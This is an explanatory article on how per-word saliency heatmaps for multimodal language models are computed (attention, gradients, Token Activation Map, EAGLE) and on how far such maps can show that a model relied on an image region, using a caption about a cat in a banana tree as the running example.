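# Can a heatmap verify that a multimodal model relied on the cat when it said "cat"?

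## What would a heatmap for the word "cat" have to show to count as evidence?

A multimodal model is a language model that takes an image as well as text and writes text in reply, such as a caption for a photograph. Researchers have built several methods that produce a heatmap for any single word of the caption. The heatmap gives each small part of the image a score, drawn over the picture in colour, that is meant to show how much that part mattered for the word. A heatmap for "cat" that highlights the cat can be evidence that the model wrote the word because of the cat, depending on how one interprets the heatmap, and people interpret these heatmaps in several quite different ways.

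### From picture to caption

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) open *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* with the photograph and caption that will serve as the example throughout. ("MLLM" stands for multimodal large language model.) The prompt was "Describe this image." and the model wrote: "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves." Next to the caption, they present a heatmap as the answer to the question of where the model saw the cat.

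The system first cuts the photograph into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and a further step converts that vector into a visual token, a form the language model can process. The prompt is also split into tokens, each one a word or a piece of a word. The language model receives all these tokens as one sequence, usually with the visual tokens ahead of the user's text, and passes it through many layers. In each layer, every position can draw information from the positions before it.

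The caption then comes out one token at a time. At the end of the sequence, the model compares its current vector with a stored weight vector for every token in its vocabulary. The comparison gives each token a score, and the scores become probabilities. The model picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the whole procedure for the next one. (In the example "perched" takes two rounds, "per" and then "ched".) Chen and colleagues write the probability of the token at step *t* as

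$$p(y_t \mid \mathbf{x}, \text{prompt}, y_{<t})$$

where **x** is the image and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> stands for all the caption tokens already written. For "cat" the earlier text is just "A". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model at this point gives "cat" a probability of 0.62, "small" 0.11 and "monkey" 0.06.

By the time the model reaches "bananas", near the end of the caption, it has already written "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green", and a reader who had never seen the photograph could make a decent guess at the next word. A word's language prior is the probability that the model gives it from the text alone, without usable image content. This prior is probably high for "bananas" and probably low for "cat", which comes straight after "A", so "cat" is an easier test case than most caption words.

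The model relies on a region for a word if changing that region changes the probability of the word. In symbols, for a region *R*, the quantity of interest is

$$p(\text{"cat"} \mid \mathbf{x}, \text{prompt}, \text{"A"}) - p(\text{"cat"} \mid \mathbf{x}_{R\ \text{changed}}, \text{prompt}, \text{"A"})$$

If painting over the cat lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.62 to 0.05 (invented numbers again), the model relied heavily on that region. The "A" before "cat" has to stay the same for both the original and the altered picture. If the model writes freely about the altered picture, it might begin "Green bananas hang", which leaves no matching position at which to compare the probability of "cat". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, reject such comparisons for multimodal models for this reason. But a fixed prefix (earlier words that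 the experimenter holds constant) removes that difficulty, and Chen and colleagues' formula includes one.

### Convincing maps and faithful maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that many papers had conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A heatmap for "cat" is plausible if it highlights what a person would point to, which is the cat. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right, and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

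Faithfulness is harder to establish, because nobody has an independent record of the model's "reasoning process" to compare the map with. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the field lacks a standard definition of it. In practice, researchers use a measurable substitute. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a paper on multimodal models, sets the goal of ranking the image and prompt tokens by how much the model relies on them, so that removing the top-ranked tokens first makes the response's likelihood fall fastest. From here on, "faithfulness" means only how well the heatmap's ranking of regions agrees with the model's reliance on them.

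Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking experts which maps are faithful cannot work, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject human-made answer keys, because an explanation method should work on the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and an answer key records what the model *should* have used. A hand-drawn outline of the cat is such a key, so a map that matches it agrees with a person's idea of the right evidence, which may not be the evidence the model used.

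They also describe a fictional heatmap over text that helps its users while giving them no true information about the model. The tool highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with sensible-looking maps and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answers. An equivalent tool for images would highlight the cat whenever the caption is correct, regardless of whether the model relied on the cat.

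A heatmap gives each region its own score, which assumes that regions contribute more or less independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as an assumption that heatmap methods make, and decline to endorse it. It fails if the cat's head alone is enough for the model to say "cat" and so is the rest of its body. Painting over either one then changes nothing, painting over both changes a great deal, and no single score per region describes this well. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will be faithful on every input, and propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, a given task or even a single input. The map of the cat in the banana tree could therefore be sound even if the method that made it fails on other pictures, but good average results for the method wouldn't show that this map is sound.

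### Four claims that one map can suggest

Descriptions of these maps tend to use a word like "relevant". *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026), which builds a study of art descriptions on Li and colleagues' method, describes the maps as locating the regions "most relevant to each generated word". Relevant how? A reader of the "cat" map could take away any of these:

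- Location: the bright area lies on the cat.
- Specificity: the map depends on this model and this word, so that another model or another word would have given a different map.
- Reliance: changing the cat's region changes the probability of "cat".
- Recognition: the model correctly identified a cat, and that is why it wrote the word.

Only location can be read off the picture. The others can each fail while the colour stays where it is.

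A heatmap for "cat" would have to be specific to that word. A program that ignored the model and coloured whatever object stood out most from its background might well colour the cat in the banana-tree photograph, but it would do the same for "tree", for "with" and for the full stop. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with an older technique, the class activation map, which gave "with" and the final full stop of a caption stronger activations than the objects in the picture. In another caption, the map for "fork" also highlighted the area belonging to "plate", an earlier word. The heatmap would also have to depend on the model, and it can fail to do so even if it colours the cat exactly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a rule from the older literature that a method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same after someone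 replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers.

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) give a real example of testing for reliance in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*. For the question "Is there a tennis racket?", they replaced the computed heatmap with the box a human annotator had drawn around the racket, which located it as well as any heatmap could. They then removed the boxed region step by step, and the model's confidence in its answer barely changed. They attribute this to the text already carrying enough information to sustain the answer, and they conclude that the removal test failed because it gave a "perfect" explanation a terrible score. That seems only half right. The box shows perfectly where the racket is, but it is still in dispute whether it shows what the model used, and the flat confidence curve is some evidence that it doesn't. Ky and colleagues do establish that a flat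 curve has more than one possible cause. A model might never have used the racket, or it might have used both the racket and the wording of the question, with either one sufficient.

A model can misidentify an object even when the heatmap marks the right place and the model relied on what is there. Chen and colleagues studied questions of the form "Is there a snowboard in the image?" that models had answered wrongly. Their method searches for the regions whose presence or absence most changes the probability of the correct answer. When LLaVA-1.5, an open model, reported a snowboard that was not there, the search led to a surfboard. The map marked the object that drove the answer, which the model had mistaken for a snowboard. The same could happen with a cat-shaped cushion in the banana tree. The map for "cat" would cover the cushion, and painting over the cushion would make "cat" unlikely,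 but there would be no cat. The wrong caption would not count against the heatmap, which would accurately show what the model relied on.

A faithful heatmap for "cat" may also highlight something other than the cat. If a model had learned to write "cat" whenever an image contained a certain kind of branch, a faithful map would highlight the branch. People would find that map implausible, but it would be more useful than one that highlighted the cat, because it would show what the model relied on.

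### Reading a dim map as a sign of guesswork

Researchers already use word maps as evidence, and one such use shows how much an inference from a map can take for granted. Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, wanted to know whether the explanations that multimodal models write out step by step match the images in front of them. Their benchmark consists of 3,000 pairs of photographs, identical except for edits that recolour, remove or move an object, and they ran 12 models on it. To diagnose the failures they turned to Li and colleagues' maps. In the form that Lv and colleagues give, the score of image position *j* for a word *w* is

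$$A_j(w) = \mathbf{h}_j^{\top}\mathbf{w}_w$$

Here **h**<sub>j</sub> is the vector at that position after the last layer, and **w**<sub>w</sub> is the word's weight vector, which the model also uses when it selects its output words. A high score means that the patch's vector points towards the word's vector.

They use the sentence "The red car is moving" as an example. If the map for "red" concentrates on a blue region, they conclude that the model has misperceived the colour. If the map for "car" is low across the whole image, they conclude that the model is writing from its language prior, with no visual evidence for a car. They apply the same reasoning to a description that included a "purple" bus. The activation for "purple" was scattered over the picture, which they take as mathematical confirmation that the word came from linguistic habit.

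"Confirm" is too strong, because the inference depends on several assumptions that the map cannot establish. One is that any visual evidence for "car" would still be present at the image positions after the last layer, as a vector pointing towards "car". But the model computes the next word at the end of the text, and information about the car may have moved there in an earlier layer, leaving little trace at the image positions. In the usual design, the image positions also come before the caption and draw only on what precedes them, so their vectors and the raw score for "car" would be the same even if the model had never written "car". Chen and colleagues object more broadly that activation maps lack a direct causal link between input and output.

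"Low" also needs a scale. Li and colleagues' full method subtracts a weighted blend of the maps for earlier words, so that the map for "plate" doesn't show up in the map for "fork". It then rescales the scores of the image patches together with those of the text tokens. Both steps can dim a map for reasons unrelated to whether the model guessed the word. If "vehicle" already appears in the caption, the subtraction may remove part of the map for "car". If one word in the prompt scores very high, the rescaling makes every patch look faint. The plain formula above avoids both problems, but its raw scores may not be comparable between words, because one word's weight vector may be longer than another's.

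The last assumption, that a word without a bright patch must come from the language prior, can be wrong. A wet road, a kerb and a row of parking meters could together make "car" likely without any one patch scoring high. To distinguish this guess from one based on the words alone, one has to keep "The red" in place, change the image and see whether the probability of "car" changes. Swapping in a single blank image is not quite enough because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a word's probability can rise and then fall as more of the image appears, ending up close to where it started. A word that does not depend on the image should keep about the same probability through all of those changes.

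## How is a heatmap for a single word computed?

A heatmap begins as a list of numbers, one for each patch of the image. For LLaVA-1.5, the list has 576 entries, which software arranges in a 24-by-24 grid and draws over the photograph. Most methods compute the numbers from the model's attention weights, its gradients or the vectors at the image positions. EAGLE, a method by Chen and colleagues, instead removes parts of the picture and measures how the probability of the word changes.

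### Attention weights

Within each layer of the language model, components called attention heads move information between positions. While the model processes one position, each head assigns a weight to that position and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to 1. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, write the weights of head *h* in layer *ℓ* as

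$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell,h} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The query vector **q** belongs to the position that the model is processing, *K* holds one key vector for every position it can draw on, and *d*<sub>h</sub> is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The softmax gives each position a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. A position gets a large weight when its key points in roughly the same direction as the query. The heatmap shows only the weights on visual tokens.

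The attention weights relevant to the choice of "cat" are those at the position of "A", the last token in the sequence when the model makes that choice. It is easy to use the weights at the position of "cat" by mistake, but the model computes those after it has written "cat", and they help to produce the next word, "is". *DEX-AR* (2026), which presents a method for per-word maps, correctly uses the last position in the sequence at the moment the model generates the word.

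LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single word also has 1,024 maps to choose from or combine. *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes the simplest approach, aggregating over all heads and layers. Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, do the same for models that answer questions about charts, and check the maps separately with a deletion test. But when Kang and colleagues averaged the maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the result was sparse and noisy, so they looked for a few good heads instead.

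They ran the model on 1,000 pairs of an image and a phrase describing something in it. For each pair, they kept the heads that gave enough of their weight to the image as a whole (at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). In each remaining map they marked the patches with above-average weight, grouped the marked patches that touched each other, and computed the spatial entropy

$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i)\log P(C_i)$$

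where *P*(*C*<sub>i</sub>) is the share of marked patches that fall in group *i*. If all the marked patches form a single blob, the entropy is 0. If they form four groups of equal size, it is log 4, or about 1.39. Kang and colleagues recorded the ten heads with the lowest entropy for each pair and ranked the heads by how often they made the ten. Head 24 of layer 14 came first in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The final map is the sum of the maps from the top three heads, after some smoothing.

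This procedure selects heads whose attention is compact, so a compact blob in the final map is partly a result of the selection. Kang and colleagues checked separately, using object masks, whether the blob lies on the right object. They took the query from the last token of a phrase in the input, so using the same three heads to explain a word that the model generated assumes that the heads behave the same way for generated words.

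Researchers also disagree about which layers to use. *ChartGaze* (2025), which compares attention with eye-tracking data on charts, averages over the first few layers, on the view that text and image interact there. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found the strongest attention to visual tokens in the intermediate layers, and repeated the analysis on a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B. In *From Redundancy to Relevance*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues (2024) report that the image's share of attention fell quickly over the first five layers and was below 2% after the third.

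Some of this disagreement probably comes from how each group combined the heads. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention* takes the strongest attention any head in the layer gives to a visual token, while Zhang and colleagues add up the attention to the whole image. A layer in which one head concentrates on the cat and 31 heads give the image almost nothing would score high on the first measure and low on the second. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention* also found that attention to the image weakens over the course of the response. It studied step-by-step reasoning, but if captions behave the same way, the map for "leaves" is computed from weaker attention than the map for "cat".

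Even with the right position, heads and layers, an attention weight is only half of what a head contributes. *Tracing the Evidence* writes the update that the heads of one layer make to the vector at position *j* as

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{h}\sum_{i<j} \alpha_{ji}^{h}\,\mathbf{f}_i^{h}$$

Here α is the attention weight, and **f**<sub>i</sub> is the vector the head carries over from position *i*. A patch with a large weight can still contribute little if its vector is small, or if vectors from other patches cancel it. VTRACE, the paper's proposed method, therefore subtracts the average image vector from each patch's **f**, multiplies the remainder by the attention weight, and scores how well the result lines up with the whole update Δ.

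VTRACE also adds up indirect routes, in which a patch influences an earlier word and that word influences the target. In one of the paper's examples, the patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th out of 176 when only direct contributions counted. It rose to 51st when the method followed the single strongest route, and to 2nd when the method added up all routes, including those through words such as "wearing" and "badge". An ordinary attention map leaves out these indirect routes, so it could miss a lot for "bananas", which has ten caption words before it, but probably less for "cat", which has only the prompt and "A" between it and the image.

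An attention map measures how much weight the chosen heads assigned to each patch, but not how the heads used the information in that patch. Computing the map doesn't require changing the image.

### Gradients

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes by a tiny amount. In a heatmap for "cat", the first number is the model's score for "cat" before the scores become probabilities, and the second is some number inside the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces how researchers have turned gradients into heatmaps for image classifiers. Grad-CAM is the method people most often apply to multimodal models.

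Grad-CAM works on the vectors in one layer of the model. Each vector has many entries, often thousands. Entry *k*, collected across all the patches, forms a small map called a channel, *A*<sub>k</sub>. Grad-CAM gives every channel a weight, which is the average slope of the word's score *z* with respect to that channel, and then adds up the weighted channels at each patch *j*:

$$\omega_k = \text{average over } j \text{ of } \frac{\partial z}{\partial A_{k,j}}, \qquad \text{heat}_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \omega_k A_{k,j}\Big)$$

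In an invented example, two channels have weights 2 and −1. A patch on the cat with the values 3 and 1 gets a heat of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A patch on the branch with the values 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which the formula replaces with 0. As a result, a patch that counts against the word looks the same on the finished map as a patch that makes no difference.

LLaVA-CAM, by Zhang and colleagues, adapts this to multimodal models. The original version adds up the scores of all the tokens in the answer, so its map explains the answer as a whole. To explain a single word, one uses that word's score alone, as *SurgXBench* (2025) does in its benchmark for surgery. LLaVA-CAM then adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages the maps. The noise is only meant to steady the result. LLaVA-CAM doesn't remove the cat to test whether the model still says "cat".

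Both papers describe taking the channels from the last layer of the language model, but strictly speaking, the gradient at the image positions there is zero. After that layer, no information can move from the image positions to the end of the sequence, where the model computes "cat". Li and colleagues instead use the word's weight vector as the channel weights. The score is the product of that vector and the final vector at the end of the sequence, so the weight vector is exactly the gradient there. They point out that Grad-CAM with these weights is the same as projecting the image vectors onto the word's weights, which is the starting point of their own method.

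At an earlier layer, the gradient at the image positions is no longer zero, because attention heads in later layers can still carry information from the cat's patches to the end of the sequence. The map then depends on which layer is used. In Zhang and colleagues' maps for science questions, the heat gathered on the relevant part of the picture in the early layers and scattered in the deeper ones. They place the point where the image stops contributing at layer 12 for science questions in LLaVA-1.5, at layer 18 for questions about text in images, and at layer 24 for questions about whether an object is present. They treat these differences as a finding about the model, but the differences also give anyone who wants a single map of the cat a reason to ask which layer it came from.

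The slope measures how the score responds to a tiny change in the image, so it can miss the effect of a large change such as painting over the cat. Suppose the score for "cat" rises as more of the cat comes into view and levels off once a quarter of it is visible. With the whole cat in the picture, the slope is zero, although removing the cat would bring the score down to its lowest point. A gradient map could then leave the cat dark. SurgXBench treats its Grad-CAM maps as a soft measure that does not fully capture the model's reasoning.

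Some methods combine gradients with attention. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient, keeps the positive gradients and adds up the results over a chosen range of layers:

$$L = \sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{h} F_h \odot \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_h}\right)$$

*F*<sub>h</sub> is the attention map of head *h*, *y* is the output score, and ⊙ denotes patch-by-patch multiplication. A patch now stands out only if it has a large attention weight and there is an indication that increasing that weight would raise the score. DEX-AR also weights heads that attend to the image more heavily than those that mostly attend to text. It uses each head's strongest visual attention for this, because an average over patches would favour large objects such as the sky over small ones such as a tennis ball.

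### Projection onto the word's weights

Li and colleagues' Token Activation Map (TAM) starts by projecting each image vector onto the word's weights, as Lv and colleagues did with the "purple" bus. It then sets negative scores to zero. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* relates TAM to the logit lens, a group of techniques that project a model's internal vectors onto its vocabulary to see which words they resemble.

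What TAM adds is a correction for earlier words. It computes a map for every token in the prompt and in the caption so far, and blends them into one context map:

$$E_j = \sum_k \frac{r_k}{\sum_m r_m}\, A_j(k)$$

*A*<sub>j</sub>(*k*) is the score of patch *j* for the earlier token *k*. The weight *r*<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly the vector at that token's position points towards the word under study, so closely related words count for more. If an earlier token is the same as the word under study, TAM gives it a weight of zero to avoid subtracting the word from itself.

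TAM then looks for the multiple of the context map that comes closest to the word's own map *A*, and subtracts it. "Closest" means that the sum of the squared differences is as small as possible, which gives

$$s = \frac{\sum_j A_j E_j}{\sum_j E_j^2}, \qquad \bar{A}_j = \max(0,\ A_j - sE_j)$$

An invented example with four patches shows the effect on "bananas". The scale is (2×4 + 1×1 + 4×1 + 1×0) / (16 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 13/18, or about 0.72.

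| | Cat | Branch | Bananas | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score for "bananas" | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Context map | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Context map × 13/18 | 2.89 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Difference | −0.89 | 0.28 | 3.28 | 1 |
| Refined map | 0 | 0.28 | 3.28 | 1 |

The cat disappears from the map for "bananas", and the bananas stand out more clearly. But the formula removes whatever this map shares with the maps for earlier words, so the cat's patches would disappear even if they had helped make "bananas" likely.

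The word "banana" in "banana tree", four words before "bananas" in the caption, is a harder case. The two are different tokens, so the rule for repeated tokens doesn't apply, and they are so closely related that "banana" could dominate the blend. If the context map were (1, 1, 4, 0) instead, again with invented numbers, the scale would be 19/18 and the refined map would be about (0.94, 0, 0, 1). The map for "bananas" would then be dark on the bananas and brightest on the leaves.

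Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but the name is too strong for what the method does. In causal research, researchers intervene by changing one thing and observing what follows. TAM changes neither the image nor anything inside the model. Li and colleagues consider interventions impractical for models with so many tokens, and their estimate instead compares the word's map with other maps from the same run. In the usual design, the caption would stay the same even if someone directly altered the final vectors at the image positions.

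To check the causal claim, Li and colleagues replaced the word's map with the map for a random earlier word. The overlap with the object's outline fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of the original value. This is good evidence that TAM gives different words different maps, but it is not evidence that changing the highlighted patches would change the word.

Like TAM, *LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) uses causal language this way. It presents a tool that builds a causal graph for a chosen word from attention values in the last layer, then uses the graph to propose a set of image tokens whose removal may change the word. Testing that prediction still requires removing the tokens.

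*Needle in a Patched Haystack*, by Zimmermann and Boussard, examines related maps from the document-search system ColPali, which show the similarity between image patches and text tokens. The paper finds these maps fragile and often misleading. ColPali's maps differ from TAM's, but both assume that a patch matters to a word if their vectors are similar.

### Search by removing regions

EAGLE needs nothing from inside the model, only the probabilities of its output tokens. It first divides the photograph into regions with SLICO, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into what researchers call superpixels. Chen and colleagues' tests go up to 64 regions. For any set of regions *S*, EAGLE then computes two scores. For the single word "cat", with "A" held fixed, they are

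$$\text{insight}(S) = p(\text{"cat"} \mid \text{only } S,\ \text{prompt},\ \text{"A"})$$

$$\text{necessity}(S) = 1 - p(\text{"cat"} \mid \text{everything except } S,\ \text{prompt},\ \text{"A"})$$

The insight score is high if the regions in *S* are enough for the model to write "cat" without the rest of the picture. The necessity score is high if "cat" becomes unlikely when those regions are removed. EAGLE adds the two scores and looks for the regions that give the highest total. To explain a phrase or a whole caption, it sums the scores over the tokens.

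With 64 regions there are 2<sup>64</sup> possible sets, far too many to try, so EAGLE uses a greedy search. It tests every region alone and keeps the best one, then tests each remaining region together with the first and keeps the best pair. It continues this way until it has put all the regions in order. The table shows this search on an invented picture with four regions. Given the whole image, the model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.62.

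| Region added | Probability with only the chosen regions | Probability without them | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's head | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Cat's body | 0.60 | 0.06 | 1.54 |
| Branch | 0.62 | 0.04 | 1.58 |
| Leaves | 0.62 | 0.03 | 1.59 |

Suppose that in the first round the body alone scored only 0.75 and the branch and leaves scored less, so the search picked the head first. Removing the head leaves "cat" at 0.40 because the body is still there, and removing both lowers it to 0.06. The search detects this because it tests the body after removing the head, which partly addresses the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg's independence assumption raises. It would still miss a pair of regions that matter only together if neither scored high enough on its own to be picked early.

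Turning this order into colours introduces a distortion. In the published algorithm, the first region gets a brightness of 0, and each later region gets the brightness of the one before it minus the change in the total score:

$$b_1 = 0, \qquad b_i = b_{i-1} - |F_i - F_{i-1}|$$

*F*<sub>i</sub> is the total after *i* regions. In the example, this gives 0, −0.44, −0.48 and −0.49, which become 1, 0.10, 0.02 and 0 after rescaling. The cat's body is almost as dark as the branch, although it raised the score eleven times as much. Under this rule, a larger increase makes a region darker relative to the one before it, although Chen and colleagues write that larger increases mark more influential regions. The map still keeps the regions in order, so an EAGLE map is safer to read as a ranking than as a measure of how much each region contributed.

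EAGLE comes closest to the definition of reliance because it changes regions of the image and records the probability of the word. However, its results depend on how the model responds to an image with missing regions. Wang and colleagues note that removing a feature also introduces noise, whose effect is hard to separate from that of the missing feature. EAGLE's search also optimizes nearly the same quantities that deletion and insertion tests measure, which gives it an advantage over other methods on those tests.

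### From scores to a picture

All these methods produce coarse scores, which software then smooths for display. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture 336 pixels wide into 24 columns of patches, each 14 pixels wide. LVLM-Interpret enlarges its relevancy maps to the size of the original image by bilinear interpolation, which blends the scores gradually between patch centres. If one patch scores 1 and its neighbour 0, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.5. The smoothed heatmap can seem to follow the cat's back, although the method computed only one score for each 14-by-14-pixel patch.

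EAGLE's maps have sharp edges because SLICO, the segmentation method, draws region boundaries where the colours change. The outline of the cat can therefore appear in the map because the cat is a different colour from the leaves. The model affects how the regions are ranked, but not their shapes.

Smoothing affects which bright patches remain in the heatmap. Kang and colleagues blur each map before adding it to the others. TAM uses a filter that moves a window of three by three patches across the map, sorts the nine scores, and gives the most weight to the middle of the sorted list. This suppresses a lone bright patch among dim neighbours, which Li and colleagues regard as noise. They observe that such noise usually comes in clusters of one to five patches. A small object can also cover one to five patches, and the filter can't distinguish it from noise. This step might therefore weaken the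 scores for a distant cat, high in the tree, more than those for the large one in the photograph.

Normalisation has the greatest power to mislead. Most software stretches the scores of each map to fill the whole colour scale, often with the min-max formula

$$\text{displayed}_j = \frac{A_j - \min A}{\max A - \min A}$$

Suppose one invented map of four patches has the scores 10, 11, 14 and 10, and another has 0.010, 0.011, 0.014 and 0.010. When stretched to run from 0 to 1, both become 0, 0.25, 1 and 0, so the pictures are identical even though one set of scores is a thousand times the other. The highest patch is always fully bright, however low its score. An attention map can therefore show red over the cat even when the whole image received less than 2% of the attention. If the model attended less to the image when it said "leaves" than when it said "cat", the same stretching would hide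 the drop.

LLaVA-CAM divides by the maximum without subtracting the minimum. This turns both invented maps into about 0.71, 0.79, 1 and 0.71, so patches that were black are now fairly bright, even though the underlying scores have not changed.

TAM avoids part of this problem by scaling the image patches and text tokens together. Scaled on its own, the refined map for "bananas" would become about (0, 0.08, 1, 0.30). If one text token scored 10 and the lowest score overall were 0, the same map would become (0, 0.03, 0.33, 0.10). This preserves the comparison with the text but makes the brightness of the bananas depend on the prompt. Comparing maps for different words or models requires the scores from before normalisation, and those may lack a common unit.

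The last step is to choose the colours. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* uses rainbow colour scales because they are the norm for such maps, but acknowledges that they are controversial. One objection is that they make a steady rise in the scores look like bands of blue, green, yellow and red, with borders that don't exist in the scores.

### What each method costs

Chen and colleagues measured the time and graphics memory that it took to explain a word in a caption. Their comparison includes iGOS++, another gradient-based method. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B, two open models, they report:

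| Method | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: time | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: memory | LLaVA-1.5 7B: time | LLaVA-1.5 7B: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 4.9 s | 18.75 GB | 1.7 s | 16.60 GB |
| LLaVA-CAM | 24.5 s | 44.26 GB | 17.1 s | 36.73 GB |
| iGOS++ | 53.1 s | 82.14 GB | 33.5 s | 93.12 GB |
| EAGLE | 435.6 s | 18.03 GB | 283.2 s | 16.31 GB |

EAGLE took more than seven minutes to explain one word on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, about 89 times as long as TAM, because its greedy search takes many steps. By Chen and colleagues' count, ordering *N* regions takes ½*N*² + ½*N* steps. For 64 regions that is 2,080 steps, at about a fifth of a second each. With 128 regions, the search would take 8,256 steps and nearly half an hour, if each step took as long. Explaining all 13 words of the banana-tree caption one by one with 64 regions would take about an hour and a half.

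Part of the order reverses when the methods are compared by memory use. A gradient method has to keep the results of intermediate steps so that it can work backwards from the word's score, and iGOS++ needed more than 80 GB on both models. EAGLE only runs the model forwards, though many times, so it needed about as much memory as TAM. Chen and colleagues call EAGLE "lightweight", which is fair for memory but plainly wrong for time. They more or less concede this when they list the slow search among its limitations.

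Their comparison leaves out plain attention maps, which need no gradients or repeated runs. Hutchinson and colleagues describe their version as fast. But the optimised attention routines that many models use do not return the attention weights, so Li and colleagues had to rewrite one before they could test attention methods.

A tool that has to colour every word of a caption while the user waits will probably use attention or projection because they are faster, so its maps won't have been tested by changing the picture. One can still run that test afterwards on a few important words. Checking a finished map takes far fewer runs than searching for the best one, because the map already gives the order in which to remove regions. With 64 regions, removing them one at a time in that order takes 64 altered pictures.

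## How often do the maps land on the named object, and what does that prove?

You can compare a heatmap with an outline of the cat without running the model again. People have already outlined the objects in thousands of public photographs, so software can score a map almost at once. Li and colleagues ranked TAM against other methods this way.

### Hits and overlap

The pointing game, which *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced for image classifiers, uses only the brightest point of each map. If that point is on the named object, it counts as a hit; otherwise, it counts as a miss. Accuracy is the fraction of maps that score a hit.

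Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. Software picks a threshold and keeps the patches above it, which gives a bright region *B*. If *G* is the region inside the outline, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap G|}{|B \cup G|}$$

Suppose the cat covers 100 patches. One map highlights 25 patches, all on the cat's head. Its brightest point is on the cat, so it scores a hit in the pointing game, but its IoU is 25/100, or 25%. Another map highlights 200 patches, including the whole cat, so its IoU is 100/200, or 50%. Its brightest point is on a leaf, so it scores a miss in the pointing game.

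The two measures also disagree in practice. *Top-down Neural Attention* tested plain and contrastive versions of its method. The contrastive version subtracts, for example, the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, the contrastive maps hit the object more often than the plain maps, 53.8% of the time versus 43.6%. But when used to draw a box around a picture's main object, the contrastive maps failed more often, 57.0% of the time versus 38.7%. They tended to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they could hit the object without showing its full extent.

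Either score also needs a baseline. A program that always pointed at the centre of the picture, without using a model, scored 69.5% on another collection, PASCAL VOC 2007, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. One established explanation method scored 68.1% there on one of the networks. On COCO, where the pictures are more crowded, the same program scored 27.7%.

### TAM's scores on COCO captions

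Li and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, write one-sentence captions for a set of 5,000 COCO photographs. They computed a map for each word and scored the nouns that matched the name of an outlined object. An automatic rule, Otsu's method, set the threshold for each map. If a word had several tokens, the best of their maps counted. The object score is the average IoU over all these words. COCO outlines only 80 kinds of object, including cats and bananas, so the average excludes words such as "leaves". It also excludes hallucinated objects, such as a cat that isn't in the photograph, because they have no outline.

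They scored function words separately. Words such as "is" and "the" name nothing in the picture, so Li and colleagues treat an entirely dark map as the right answer. The function-word score is the share of patches that stay below the average threshold for the nouns in the same caption. The combined score, F1-IoU, is

$$\text{F1-IoU} = \frac{2 \times \text{object} \times \text{function}}{\text{object} + \text{function}}$$

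which stays low unless both parts are high.

| Method | Object words | Function words | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 27.37% | 68.44% | 39.10% |
| Grad-CAM | 21.23% | 51.93% | 30.14% |
| AttnLRP (gradients and attention combined) | 9.92% | 52.41% | 16.69% |
| Raw attention | 8.20% | 92.87% | 15.07% |
| Grad-Rollout (another gradient method) | 1.27% | 99.51% | 2.51% |

TAM's 27.37% is an average overlap (IoU), not the share of maps that landed on the object. The hit rate could be much higher, since a map that covers only the cat's head is a hit with a low IoU. Raw attention's hit rate could also be higher than its IoU suggests. Its maps highlight very few patches, so they score high on "the", and low on "cat" even if the patches are in the right place.

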